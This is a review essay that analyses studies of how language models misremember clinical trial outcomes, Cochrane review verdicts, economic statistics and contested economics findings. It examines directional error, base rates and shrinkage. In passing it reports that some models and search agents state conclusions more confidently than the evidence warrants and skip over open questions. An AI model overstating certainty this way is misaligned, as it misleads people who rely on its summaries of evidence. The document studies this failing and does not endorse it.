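Fezzi concludes that every model recalls too many trials as stopped. Of the trials that Claude Opus 5.5 recalled as terminated, 30% had been completed. The figure was 53% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and the other two models fell in between. A simple lean toward success would produce the opposite error, in which models recall abandoned trials as completed.

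The percentages look more dramatic than they are because 75.4% of the trials had completed. Suppose a model recalls 13% of outcomes incorrectly, as Claude did, and is equally likely to be wrong about completed and stopped trials. Out of 1,000 trials, it would recall 98 of the 754 completed trials as stopped and correctly recall 214 of the 246 stopped trials. Of the 312 trials it recalled as stopped, 98 (31%) would actually have completed, which is close to Claude's figure of 30%.

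The same calculation works for the other models:

| Model | Exact identifier given | Recalled outcomes correct | "Stopped" memories that would be wrong if both error rates were equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 87% | 31% |
| GPT-5.5 | 63% | 79% | 45% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 43% | 82% | 40% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 46% | 72% | 54% |

DeepSeek's calculated 54% is also close to its actual 53%. So the models may have been about equally likely to misremember either outcome, and have made more mistakes about completed trials only because there were three times as many of them. The calculation assumes that the trials for which a model gave a definite outcome had the same ratio of completed to stopped as the whole sample. Fezzi has released every reply, so anyone could check this by counting the errors in each direction.

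If the error rates were equal, the models did not lean toward success. They also showed no sign of filling gaps in their memory with the most common outcome, since a model that answered "completed" whenever it was unsure would make most of its mistakes on stopped trials. DeepSeek was right 72% of the time, less than the roughly 75% it would have scored by always answering "completed".

Whether the errors count as directional depends on the measure. In the example of 1,000 trials, 98 errors go toward stopping and 32 toward completion, which gives a directional error score of about 51 toward stopping, but the accuracy gap is zero. The coin-tossing model showed a milder version of this combination on the uneven test. Using a model's recall to estimate how often cancer trials stop would give too high a figure (31% instead of 25% in the example), even though the model is equally reliable about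 both outcomes.

The models' prior probability that a trial completes may also be too low. When Fezzi asked for the chance that each trial would complete, the models' average estimates ranged from 66% to 71%, below the true rate of 75%. A low prior would make the models more likely to recall a completed trial as stopped when their memory of it is uncertain. But the models recognised so many of these trials that their estimates probably include some of the same recall errors.

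Trials also often stop early for reasons other than whether the drug works. Fezzi sorted the recorded reasons for 434 stopped trials, including older ones outside the recall test. Recruitment problems accounted for 28%, administrative, business or funding reasons for 17%, and the drug's efficacy or the futility of continuing for only 16%. A completed trial, meanwhile, can find that a drug doesn't work. A model that vaguely recalls such a trial as a disappointment might answer "terminated", which would be wrong about the registry entry but roughly right about the drug. When models recall too many trials as stopped, that is therefore evidence against a lean toward recalling trials as completed, but weaker evidence about how they recall treatment effects.

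The benchmark in *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?* (Koyun, 2026) covers treatment effects and draws on 7,207 registered trials. Models had to predict the difference between treatment groups from each trial's plan. Koyun could neither confirm nor rule out that the models remembered some of the results, so their scores may reflect memory as well as prediction.

### Drug programmes and missing memories

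A model that recalls successes but not failures can give a distorted picture of a body of research, even if everything it recalls is correct. A recall test of drug programmes found a hint of this. In *Identity or Evidence?*, Brilli and Georgila (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 the names of 286 gene-disease pairs for which companies had developed drugs and tested them as far as phase 2, the middle stage of human trials. They asked for the highest phase on record and the number of programmes for each pair, and allowed "unknown" as an answer.

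Claude gave a definite answer about the outcome for 238 pairs and was right about 83.6% of them. If "unknown" counts as "did not advance beyond phase 2", accuracy over all 286 pairs is 81.8%. Brilli and Georgila do not report whether the wrong answers made programmes look more or less successful than they were.

Together, these two percentages show that the programmes Claude left as unknown were disproportionately ones that had not advanced. Claude was right about 199 of the 238 pairs it answered. Counting the 48 unknowns as "did not advance" raises the number of correct answers to 234, so 35 of those 48 programmes, or 73%, had not advanced. Among the pairs Claude did answer, only about 43% had not advanced.

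This raises the apparent success rate. Of all 286 pairs, 52% had advanced, compared with 57% of the 238 that Claude answered. Someone who asked Claude for these outcomes and dropped the unknowns would therefore overestimate the success rate, even if every remaining answer were correct. Some of the programmes labelled "not advanced" may have been unfinished, because the label describes the highest phase on record in a 2023 snapshot. Brilli and Georgila chose the pairs partly for their genetic evidence, so the size of this effect may not apply to drug development in general.

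Claude tended to recall higher numbers of programmes when the true numbers were higher. The rank correlation was 0.654 across 218 numerical answers, where 1 would mean that the two lists had the same order. This is useful evidence of memory, because a model can't easily work out from biology how many programmes a commercial database lists. But the correlation doesn't show whether Claude's numbers were too high or too low, since it would be the same if Claude had doubled every number.

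It is harder to tell whether Claude remembered the outcomes or worked them out. In another condition, the researchers asked it to predict, again from the names alone, whether each programme would advance. Its predictions were right 84.9% of the time on the same 238 pairs and matched the recalled outcomes in 93.7% of cases. Claude may have been remembering in both conditions or predicting in both.

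### Economic statistics and share prices

Like study results, economic statistics are published numbers with a definite source, and there are enough of them to measure recall errors precisely. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, asked GPT-4o for US economic figures from 1990 to September 2023, just before the end of its training data. Its answers were off by an average of 0.03 percentage points for the unemployment rate, 0.04 for inflation and 0.15 for economic growth. The mean signed errors for all three were between −0.01 and +0.01, so the model had no overall tendency to answer too high or too low.

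Recall of share prices was far less even. GPT-4o's month-end prices for Meta were off by 0.4% on average, with almost no tendency to over- or underestimate. Its prices for Apple were off by 36.4% on average, and the mean signed error was −35.1%, so nearly all of the error came from underestimates. It also underestimated Microsoft's prices, with a mean signed error of −25.7%.

Lopez-Lira and colleagues suggest that older prices make up only a small part of the training text. Share splits may also contribute. When a company divides each share into several, financial websites usually restate its old prices to match, so one day can have two correct prices, one several times the other. If a model recalled the restated price and was scored against the original, its answer would be far too low. When the researchers included the previous two months' prices in the question, the mean error for Apple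 shrank to −1.4%. GPT-4o could have used those prices to work out which version to give, or could have just stayed close to them.

For dates after its training data ended, GPT-4o's answers for the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, were 16.8% too low on average, and nearly all the errors were again in the same direction. The market had risen, but the model still gave levels close to the last ones it had learned. These answers aren't strictly recall, but they show how out-of-date knowledge can strongly bias answers in one direction even when the model has no preference for that direction.

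### Blending one release with another

In an older test, reported in *Total Recall?*, Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) found directional errors in the economic figures themselves. They asked Claude Sonnet 3.5 for quarterly US statistics going back to the 1940s, gave it no search tool, and told it to estimate when unsure. They asked each question ten times and averaged the answers. The table gives the average recalled figure minus the published one, in percentage points. Crane and colleagues subtract in the opposite order.

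| Decade | Economic growth | Inflation | Unemployment | Industrial production growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | +0.53 | +0.66 | +0.08 | −3.95 |
| 1960s | +0.45 | +0.28 | 0.00 | −3.47 |
| 1970s | −0.01 | +0.98 | +0.12 | −2.02 |
| 1980s | +0.32 | +0.59 | +0.03 | −0.75 |
| 1990s | +0.38 | +0.01 | −0.01 | −2.33 |
| 2000s | +0.37 | +0.07 | +0.04 | +0.51 |
| 2010s | +0.24 | +0.06 | −0.03 | +0.82 |

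Claude recalled economic growth as better than it was in almost every decade. But it recalled inflation as worse than it was, especially before 1990, and industrial production as much weaker until 2000. Whether the model seems too optimistic or too pessimistic about the economy therefore depends on the indicator and period tested.

Crane and colleagues also compared recalled with published growth from 1980 to 2019. Their fitted line is approximately:

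recalled growth = 1.0 + 0.75 × published growth

The slope is below 1, which indicates shrinkage. For a quarter when the economy contracted at an annual rate of 2%, the line predicts that Claude will recall a decline of only 0.5%. For growth of 7%, it predicts about 6.3%. Recalled and published growth match at about 4%. Growth was usually lower than that, so Claude's figures for most quarters are too high. Claude's prior for growth may have been around 4%, or its answers may have shrunk toward a lower, more realistic figure and also had a separate upward error.

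Part of the error comes from blending first estimates with revised figures. The US government publishes a first estimate of each quarter's growth and revises it later, sometimes by a lot. When Crane and colleagues asked for the revised figure, the answers were best described as a blend of about 59% revised figure and 41% first estimate. When they asked for the first estimate, the blend was about 66% first estimate and 34% revised figure.

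Suppose the government first reported growth of 2% and later revised it to 3%. Asked for the revised figure, a model that blends the two would answer 2.6% on average, which is too low. If the revision had been down to 1% instead, the average answer would be 1.4%, which is too high. Individual answers varied a good deal around these averages. The errors go predictably toward the other published number, so whether an answer is too high or too low depends only on which way the government revised its estimate, not on optimism or politics.

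Crane and colleagues suggest that much of the training text doesn't make clear which release it is discussing. Scientific results also exist in several versions. A trial may have an interim analysis, a conference abstract, a press release and a final paper, each with a different number. If early versions tend to report larger effects and get more coverage, a model that blended them would exaggerate the final result. Crane and colleagues did not test this, but given their finding, a tester should check a wrong answer against every version of the result before treating it as evidence of a bias toward good news.

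Claude may also have blended neighbouring quarters. In another version of the test, the researchers told it not to use any later data, but it still tended to recall higher growth for a quarter when growth in the next quarter exceeded professional forecasts. After adjusting for current and recent growth and for those forecasts, each percentage point by which next-quarter growth exceeded the forecast was associated with recalled growth that was 0.27 points higher for 1960–1989 and 0.16 points higher for 1990–2024, excluding 2020.

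The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for blended releases. The relationship, which the researchers call preliminary, disappeared without the adjustments and when they analysed the whole period from 1960 to 2024 together. If it is real, similar studies by the same team or a better-known follow-up could impair recall of a study in the same way.

The two papers' results for economic growth differ widely. Claude's answers for the 1990s had a typical error of about 1.1 percentage points and were 0.38 points too high on average. GPT-4o's answers for 1990 to September 2023 were off by an average of 0.15 points, with no directional error. The questions differed slightly, since Lopez-Lira and colleagues asked for the earliest estimate. But when Crane and colleagues also asked Claude for first estimates, its typical error was still about 1.4 points for the 1990s and 0.55 for the 2010s.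 Crane and colleagues suspect that the model or the wording of the prompt explains the difference. Shrinkage would also produce a larger directional error in the model with the weaker memory.

The prompt can also change the direction of a model's errors. Crane and colleagues asked Claude which month's data was the latest available on each day of a 60-week period starting in January 2014. For construction spending, Claude often named a month that was too old, and in some answers it described itself as "conservative". The researchers then told it to name the newer month if it was at least 51% sure. It chose months that were too old less often and months that were too new more often, and its accuracy improved. For consumer prices, where the errors had been roughly balanced, the same instruction made them lopsided and reduced accuracy. An instruction such as "do not guess" could likewise change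 the direction of a model's errors about studies.

### How false memories affect related answers

A model's faulty memory may distort its answers to more than one question. Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon (2026), in *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts*, tested four models on 1,300 yes-or-no questions about events in 2023 and 2024, such as whether *Oppenheimer* would win the Oscar for best picture. The questions came from Polymarket, a website where people bet on events. The models gave a probability for each outcome and stated anything they remembered.

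The researchers then looked at the ten questions most similar to each question. The more of those ten outcomes a model had misremembered, the worse its probability for the original question tended to be. The squared error of the probability averaged about 0.10. Compared with a partly correct memory, each additional wrong memory among the ten was associated with an increase of about 0.02 in that error, and each missing memory with an increase of about 0.007, roughly a third as much.

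This does not show that the false recall caused the poor probability estimates, since a model may do badly on both if its training data contained little about the subject. The paper's main analysis also used events that had already happened, so the models may have recalled some of the outcomes they were supposed to predict.

Bhaskara and colleagues graded the models' memories only as right, partly right or wrong. They did not count whether the models more often misremembered events as having happened or as not having happened. The direction of such errors would matter for scientific results, because a model that doesn't remember a trial may base its answer on similar trials. If it wrongly remembers several failed trials of a drug as successes, it may guess that the trial it doesn't remember also succeeded. If it mistakes successes for failures as often as the reverse, its guesses will be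 less accurate but will not necessarily favor either outcome.

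## Tests of recalled null and inconclusive findings

A trial that fails to show a benefit may be large and careful enough to show that the treatment makes little or no difference, or it may be too small or flawed to settle the question. A model that leaned toward positive results would recall both kinds of trial as showing that the treatment works. Two research groups have tested for such errors with questions based on reviews by Cochrane, an international organisation that summarises medical trials.

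The models had no documents or search tools in the main tests, so they answered from memory. But the questions were about what a whole body of research shows and did not name the review, so a wrong answer does not prove that the model misremembered a particular paper.

### How a Cochrane review reaches a verdict

Cochrane reviewers start from a narrow question, collect the relevant studies (anywhere from a few to hundreds), judge their quality and write a short conclusion (Jung, Diniz et al., 2026, *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*). The conclusion covers the size of the effect and how certain the reviewers are about it. They grade certainty on a four-level scale called GRADE. *EvidenceAgentBench* (Gumus, 2026) lists the usual wording for each level: a plain statement for high certainty, "probably" for moderate, "may" for low and "very uncertain" for very low.

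"No difference" is a finding about the size of an effect, whereas "not enough evidence" is about certainty. A Cochrane review of alpha-lipoic acid for nerve damage caused by diabetes reported the first kind of result, concluding that it probably has little or no effect on symptoms at six months. A 2011 review of long-term antibiotics for children with repeated urinary infections reported the second, concluding that larger trials were needed to find out whether the antibiotics work. The 2019 update concluded that they may reduce the risk of infection, though the benefit may be small.

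The tests label each finding as yes, no or not enough evidence. Low-certainty findings are hard to label, because "may reduce the risk" could count as a weak yes or as not enough evidence. This choice can change the labels for many of Gumus's 65 questions, which come from reviews published between July and October 2026. The reviews left the direction of the effect open for only 10 questions (15%), but they rated the certainty as low or worse for 30 (46%).

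### GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini on Cochrane questions

Wang and Chen (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering*, asked GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-4o-mini roughly 8,500 questions from Cochrane reviews. GPT-5 answered 67.8% correctly and GPT-4o-mini 60.3%. Both did best when the right answer was "Yes".

| Verdict in the answer key | Questions | GPT-5: questions answered correctly | GPT-5: answers of this kind that were right | GPT-4o-mini: questions answered correctly | GPT-4o-mini: answers of this kind that were right |
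|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 5,167 | 76% | 84% | 78% | 71% |
| No | 2,309 | 65% | 58% | 40% | 49% |
| No evidence | 1,054 | 37% | 30% | 17% | 19% |

GPT-5 answered "No evidence" more often than that was the correct verdict, and most of those answers were wrong. This does not support Wang and Chen's view that GPT-5's poor results on "No evidence" are a sign that it gives confident answers and understates uncertainty. The paper does not report how often GPT-5 gave each answer for each verdict, but the percentages are enough to work out how often it gave each answer overall. GPT-5 was right about roughly 390 inconclusive reviews. If those were 30% of its "No evidence" answers, it gave about 1,300 such answers, compared with 1,054 in the key.

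GPT-5 also gave fewer "Yes" answers (about 4,680) than the key contains. It missed about 1,240 "Yes" verdicts and wrongly answered "Yes" about 750 times, so its directional error score toward "Yes" is −18. GPT-4o-mini erred more often toward "Yes", with about 1,650 wrong "Yes" answers and 1,140 missed ones, for a score of +15.

Because "Yes" was the most common verdict, error rates are a useful check on these counts. GPT-5 missed 24% of the "Yes" verdicts and wrongly answered "Yes" to 22% of the other questions. For GPT-4o-mini, the rates were 22% and 49%. A model would have GPT-4o-mini's error rates if it recalled 29% of the answers and guessed "Yes" on 69% of the rest. The same calculation for GPT-5 gives 54% recalled and "Yes" on 48% of the guesses. Since 61% of the verdicts were "Yes", GPT-4o-mini's lean toward "Yes" could be a slight overuse of the most common answer.

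GPT-5 got about 660 inconclusive reviews wrong, and the published percentages are consistent with it answering "Yes" to all of them or to none. Even if GPT-4o-mini answered "Yes" to every inconclusive review it got wrong, that would leave about 770 wrong "Yes" answers. Those must have been to reviews with a "No" verdict, and they make up at least a third of such reviews.

GPT-4o-mini also made the opposite mistake. When asked whether antiplatelet drugs, which make blood less likely to clot, reduce deaths among people with leg pain caused by narrowed arteries, it answered "No". The review had found that they cut the risk of death by about a quarter.

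Both models were more accurate on widely cited reviews. GPT-4o-mini was right about half the time on reviews cited fewer than 10 times and almost 80% of the time on those cited over 100 times. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 59% to 79% between the same two groups. The models may remember prominent findings better. The difference could also be partly because widely cited reviews more often conclude "Yes", and both models are more accurate on those. Comparing accuracy at each citation level separately for "Yes", "No" and "No evidence" would show which explanation is right.

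Wang and Chen also tested GPT-4o-mini on guidelines. It was right 94% of the time about whether evidence supported recommendations from the American Heart Association, and most of its errors involved weak recommendations. On questions from the prose guidelines of insurers and professional societies, it was right only 56.3% of the time, and 31.6% of the time when the answer was "No". Wang and Chen blame double negatives and other complex phrasing in the guidelines. But their standard test gave the model only the question, so the guidelines' phrasing could not have confused it.

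When the researchers supplied the abstract of the right review, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on the Cochrane questions rose from 60.3% to 91.6%. Most of its errors without the abstract therefore came from failures to recall the review rather than failures to recognise a negative conclusion. The matching figure for GPT-5, 93.2%, is an extrapolation. The researchers retested 500 questions that GPT-5 had answered incorrectly, found that it answered 79% of them correctly with the abstract, and assumed that its correct answers would stay correct.

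### How the answer key affects the direction of error

An earlier test found a much stronger lean towards positive answers. In *MedREQAL*, Vladika, Schneider and Matthes (2024) asked six models 2,786 questions from Cochrane reviews published between 2018 and 2023. In the answer key, 543 treatments were "supported", 186 were "refuted" and 2,057 had "not enough information". GPT-4 answered "supported" 1,835 times and "refuted" only 5 times. Since only 543 treatments were supported, at least 1,292 of its "supported" answers were wrong. For example, one review found it unclear whether programmes to improve care for people taking many medicines bring significant benefits, but GPT-4 answered that studies had shown they do.

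Other models behaved differently. Mixtral chose "not enough information" 2,030 times, close to the number in the answer key. ChatDoctor, a small model trained on doctor-patient conversations, answered "supported" to almost everything.

The table compares each model's accuracy with what it would have scored if someone had shuffled its answers at random among the questions.

| Model and test | Accuracy | Accuracy after shuffling | Directional score toward "Yes" or "supported" |
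|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, MedREQAL | 41% | 38% | +79 |
| Mixtral, MedREQAL | 62% | 59% | +20 |
| GPT-4o-mini, Wang and Chen | 60% | 48% | +15 |
| GPT-5, Wang and Chen | 68% | 43% | −18 |

GPT-4 and Mixtral scored only about three points higher than their shuffled answers, so their labels carried little information about which treatments the reviews supported. Their scores mostly reflect which label each model defaults to when it lacks the answer. GPT-5 scored about 25 points higher than its shuffled answers.

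The answer keys differ too much to show that newer models have lost the lean. In each test, a language model read the reviews' conclusions and chose the labels. The table below includes a third, larger question set, MedRevQA, which *Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) introduced as a successor to MedREQAL.

| Questions | Reviews published | Model that chose the labels | Yes | No | Not enough evidence |
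|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedREQAL | 2018–2023 | GPT-3.5 | 19% | 7% | 74% |
| MedRevQA | 2000–2024 | GPT-4o-mini | 39% | 19% | 42% |
| Wang and Chen | 2010–2025 | GPT-4o | 61% | 27% | 12% |

All three sets come from Cochrane reviews of overlapping periods, yet the share of inconclusive verdicts ranges from 12% to 74%, most likely because the labelling models treated low-certainty findings differently. GPT-5 answered "Yes" to about 55% of Wang and Chen's questions, fewer than their answer key does. If the same answers were scored against a key with as few positive verdicts as MedRevQA's, GPT-5 would appear to lean toward positive results.

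The researchers checked samples of 100 labels and found 92% correct in both MedREQAL and MedRevQA, and 86% fully consistent with the source in Wang and Chen's set. Those checks cannot resolve the disagreement if the teams interpreted "may" differently. Expert and model labels of conclusiveness also differ. In *Classification of Cochrane Plain Language Summaries by Conclusiveness*, ChatGPT's labels matched the experts' 74% of the time.

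MedRevQA tested eight models without documents, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3. Averaged equally over the three verdicts, each model's accuracy was between 38% and 46%, where guessing would give 33%. These averages do not show whether the errors leaned positive or negative. Recall of outdated verdicts could cause errors that counteract a positive lean. Cochrane had changed its verdict on 512 of the questions, and among these, "supported" verdicts rose from 152 to 221 while inconclusive ones fell from 237 to 160. A model that remembered only the old verdicts would tend to call treatments unproven after reviewers had found that they work.

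### Hypotheses that predict no effect

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, studied how often models propose that an effect is absent. They took the background and central puzzle from 121,640 recent preprints and had 26 models suggest hypotheses. They sent each preprint's authors five of the suggestions. More than 5,000 scientists gave usable ratings of how novel, testable and probable the ideas were, and whether they would pursue them.

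A text classifier counted the null hypotheses, not the scientists, despite the paper's title. It searched the models' and the authors' hypotheses for predictions of no effect, no relationship or no difference. In a check on 10,000 papers, it found such a prediction in about 103 of the authors' sets of hypotheses and in between 1 and 33 of each model's sets. In 90.6% of the cases in the main study where the authors had predicted a null result, no model did.

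The classifier was 99.5% accurate in testing, but only about 10 in 1,000 papers had a null hypothesis from their authors, so an error rate of 5 in 1,000 could account for a large part of that count. False alarms must be rare on text written by models, since the classifier flagged some models only once in 10,000 papers. The authors also had an advantage because they knew their preliminary results, and some may have settled on a null hypothesis after seeing them.

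Proposing hypotheses is further from recall than answering the Cochrane questions. A model asked for a hypothesis has no result to remember, and it may propose an effect because effects make more interesting research, even if it would rate a null result as likely. The finding would matter for recall if models also fill gaps in their memory with effects, but Bao and colleagues did not test this.

Researchers compared tuned models with their base models to test whether instruction and preference tuning causes the shortage of null hypotheses. The tuned versions of Qwen3-4B and Ministral-3B proposed 71% and 91% fewer null hypotheses than their base models, but the tuned OLMo-3-7B proposed 3% more.

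Bao and colleagues also examined 39 million papers in medicine and social science. The share of abstracts with no null statement had been falling, but it rose after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The timing is consistent with an effect of AI but does not establish one. When the researchers had a model polish abstracts from 2019 without changing their content, the proportion of null statements stayed the same, so AI editing alone probably does not explain the rise.

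The paper's figures for the harm to science come from a simulation. It assumes that 75% of null results stay hidden when people do the research and 85% when AI does all of it. With full automation, a score for what a field knows is 0.56, compared with 0.76 if no null results are hidden. The researchers present the simulation as an illustration and did not fit its settings to their data, so it is not evidence that AI hides null results.

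### Explanations other than a positive lean

Some models may avoid saying that a question is open. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) tested six systems on 40 questions from newly accepted papers. When asked directly whether anyone had studied each question, GPT-6 Astra correctly judged 98% to be unstudied. In its normal answers, it said so plainly for only 8%, and it tended to describe related work as having already answered most of the question. The test covered whether research existed, not what it found, but a model could treat an inconclusive review the same way. Search agents show a similar tendency. In Gumus's test, when the wording of their answers did not match the certainty of the evidence, it was too strong in 78% of cases.

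Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, examined the internal activity of 22 models as they processed medical claims. A simple statistical tool could partly recover the strength of the evidence from this activity, but the grades the models gave when asked were no better than chance. This suggests that models can contain information about weak evidence without reporting it. However, much of the signal came from the wording of the claims, and it did not carry over to new topics, so it may reveal little about what the models remember.

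A model that only avoided "not enough evidence" should shift inconclusive reviews toward both "Yes" and "No" and leave clear "No" verdicts unchanged. GPT-4o-mini turned at least a third of the clear "No" verdicts into "Yes", so it must have had some other problem as well.

Inconclusive and negative findings may also be harder for models to recall because fewer texts mention them. Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026), in *LABEL*, found a similar imbalance in facts about drugs. For a sample of drugs, Wikipedia articles and research abstracts named 29% of the conditions the drugs treat, but only 16% of the conditions that make them unsafe. In closed-book tests of Qwen2.5 models, accuracy rose by 18.3 points from the smallest model to the largest on conditions that a drug treats, but by only 5.0 points on conditions that make it unsafe. When given a passage that stated the fact, the models used both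 kinds of fact equally well.

The rarity of some verdicts in training text can explain why a model does worse on them, but not which wrong answer it gives. It also doesn't explain why Mixtral chose "not enough information" more than twice as often as GPT-4 on the same questions. If rarity were the whole cause, models should do equally well on positive and negative reviews that appear equally often in their training text.

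The answer labels may also affect the results. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), changing a neutral choice between A and B into a yes-or-no question in English increased the answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some current models strongly favour "yes" and others "no". A preference for "yes" looks like optimism when the question is whether a drug prevents deaths, and like pessimism when the question is whether it causes them.

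Asking about each review in two opposite ways would separate these explanations. Suppose a review found that a drug makes no difference to the number of deaths. A tester could ask "Does the drug reduce deaths?" and, in a separate conversation, "Does the drug leave the number of deaths about the same?" The correct answers are "No" and "Yes". A model biased toward the word "yes" would answer "Yes" to both, while one biased toward positive results would answer "Yes" and then "No". A model biased only against expressing uncertainty would answer both correctly. Its errors would be on inconclusive reviews, where it would sometimes answer that there is a benefit and sometimes that there is none.

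## Tests on contested economic and political questions

Economic policy, unlike most drug trials, divides people along political lines. Economics journals contain thousands of findings that suit one camp better than the other, so a tester can check whether models are right more often about one camp's findings. In the largest such test, most models were right more often about one camp's findings, though much of the difference could arise because the models had correctly learned how published results usually turn out.

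### Findings that divide two economic camps

Lee and colleagues, who introduced the directional error score, used the EconCausal question set, which contains 10,490 findings from leading economics and finance journals. Each question includes a treatment (such as a higher minimum wage), an outcome (such as employment) and a paragraph about the setting. The model must predict whether the treatment raised the outcome, lowered it, had no significant effect or had mixed effects. The published result counts as the right answer.

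To find the divisive questions, the researchers asked four language models (one each from the GPT, Claude, Qwen and Grok families) what effect supporters of government intervention and supporters of free markets would each expect. They took the majority answer as each camp's expectation. The two expectations differed for 1,056 findings, about one in ten. The published result matched one of the two expectations in 878 of those cases, the intervention camp's in 507 and the market camp's in 371.

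Two economics professors checked 126 classifications of contested and uncontested findings. One accepted 93.6% of them and the other 98.4%. This makes gross mistakes unlikely, but the professors were approving existing labels, which is easier than assigning their own. They agreed with each other 93.3% of the time, compared with about 92.2% expected by chance given their acceptance rates.

The labelling models saw each paper's title but not the recorded result, and titles in economics sometimes reveal the result. A labelling model biased toward intervention might then label whatever result seemed sensible as the one the intervention camp expected. More of the results that models judge plausible would end up on that side, and the tested models, many of them from the same four families as the labelling models, would score better there. Repeating the labelling without titles would show whether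 this happened.

The test covered 20 models. The 13 closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service, got 72.5% of the intervention-side findings right on average and 64.1% of the market-side ones, an accuracy gap of +8.5 points when calculated from unrounded figures. The gap was +14.2 points for the seven open models, whose weights anyone can download, and it was positive for 17 of the 20 models. The directional error score averaged +2.3 for closed models and +7.3 for open ones, and was positive for 15 of the 20.

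The table gives results for 11 of the models. The last column, calculated from the published percentages, covers the other 178 contested findings, which matched neither camp's expectation.

| Model | Intervention-side findings right | Market-side findings right | Accuracy gap | Directional error score | Findings that matched neither side right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 65.5% | 48.2% | +17.2 | +6.3 | 5% |
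| GPT-5.2 | 74.4% | 64.2% | +10.2 | +0.8 | 27% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.6% | 55.8% | +12.8 | +6.2 | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68.6% | 69.5% | −0.9 | −5.9 | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.4% | 71.7% | −3.3 | −10.2 | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.3% | 65.5% | +9.8 | +10.7 | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.6% | 83.0% | −0.4 | −7.3 | 44% |
| Grok 3-mini | 81.1% | 64.4% | +16.6 | +14.5 | 11% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 77.1% | 75.5% | +1.6 | −3.9 | 13% |
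| Llama 3.3-70B | 75.5% | 58.2% | +17.3 | +12.5 | 6% |
| Qwen 3-8B | 75.5% | 55.3% | +20.3 | +16.9 | 11% |

The average directional scores amount to a modest number of answers. A typical closed model made about 270 errors on the 878 findings, and about 6 more of them leaned toward intervention than toward the market. A typical open model made about 350 errors, and about 26 more of them leaned toward intervention than toward the market.

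### How much the base rate explains

Intervention-side results make up 57.7% of the 878 findings and 59.5% of the predictions that matched one camp or the other. The models as a group therefore predicted intervention-side results only slightly more often than economists had published them. In the earlier example with these same numbers, guessing in proportion to the published shares produced an accuracy gap of 7.7 points and a directional score of zero.

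The published averages allow a rough estimate of how the models guessed, if we assume that each model recalls the same share of findings on both sides and otherwise guesses a side, "no effect" or "mixed". Under these assumptions, the averages imply that closed models chose the intervention side in about 59% of the guesses that picked a side, and open models in about 63%. If both groups had chosen it 57.7% of the time, the gap would have been about 7 points instead of 8.5 for closed models, and about 8 points instead of 14 for open models. The same assumptions imply that 59.4% of all predictions that picked a side favoured intervention, close to the 59.5% that Lee and colleagues counted.

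On this reading, the base rate accounts for most of the closed models' gap and a little over half of the open models' gap. The models may not have learned the base rate from published results, since a political lean of the right size would produce the same guesses. Either way, someone who asks about a market-side finding is more likely to get a wrong answer.

Lee and colleagues also checked whether the market-side findings were harder. GPT-5-mini rated each finding's difficulty from 1 to 5, and the researchers matched 352 findings on each side by field and difficulty. The average gap across all 20 models fell only from +10.5 to +9.5 points. This check is weaker than it appears, because GPT-5-mini was given the correct answers when it rated the findings and has a gap of +9.7 points of its own. If market-side results were less predictable for GPT-5-mini, it may have rated them as harder for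 that reason, and the matching would then have hidden part of a real lean.

The gap could also arise if models tend to predict that treatments raise outcomes and more of the intervention-side findings report increases. Adjusting for whether the published effect was an increase or a decrease reduced the intervention-side advantage by only about a tenth. After all the adjustments, the odds of a correct answer were still about 50% higher for an intervention-side finding. Rewording the prompt made little difference. Across five variants, including versions that mentioned one camp before the other, the gap stayed between 7.4 and 9.6 points for closed models and between 13.1 and 14.6 for open ones. Showing a model one related finding that favoured the market side did not reliably help.

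The gap varied by field, from +20.2 points in healthcare and +14.7 in welfare and redistribution to +1.0 in trade. A general preference for government action should have appeared in trade as well, but only 38 of the findings concerned trade, so changing two or three answers could move the trade gap by ten points. Published research may also support intervention more often in healthcare than in trade, and models that guess from that base rate would show a wider gap in healthcare.

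### Newer models and findings that suited neither side

Lee and colleagues found that recent models tended to have smaller gaps. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash did slightly better on the market side, although chance can easily shift a gap by 3 points with this many findings. GPT-5.2, also a recent model, still had a gap of +10.2.

Much of those three models' negative directional scores, which look like a market lean, comes from the uneven test, as with the coin-tossing model. Under the same guessing assumptions, it accounts for most of the score for Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, and about half of it for Opus 4.6.

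These three models also did much better on the 178 findings that matched neither camp's expectation. Most of those findings were presumably null or mixed, because the two camps usually expect opposite effects. On average, closed models got about 21% of them right and open models about 10%, far below their accuracy on the other contested findings. Opus 4.6 got 48% right. Some of the newer models may have smaller political gaps because, when unsure, they answer "no effect" or "mixed" more often than older models, which would pick a side. Grok 4.1 Fast does not fit this explanation, since its gap was close to zero but it got 13% of these findings right.

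For most of the models, the tendency to report an effect where economists found none or a mixed one was a bigger problem than the political gap. GPT-4o-mini got 95% of the null and mixed findings wrong, compared with 52% of the market-side ones. It similarly tended to answer "Yes" to Cochrane questions whose correct answer was "No".

These results do not show whether a model answered correctly because it remembered the paper or because it worked out the likely effect from the paragraph about the setting. Lee and colleagues list distinguishing the two as a next step. The test shows which results models expect when given a description of the study. A model that only half remembers an economics paper would probably rely on the same expectations to fill in the rest, but the errors in this test may include few failures of memory.

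### When expert economists disagree

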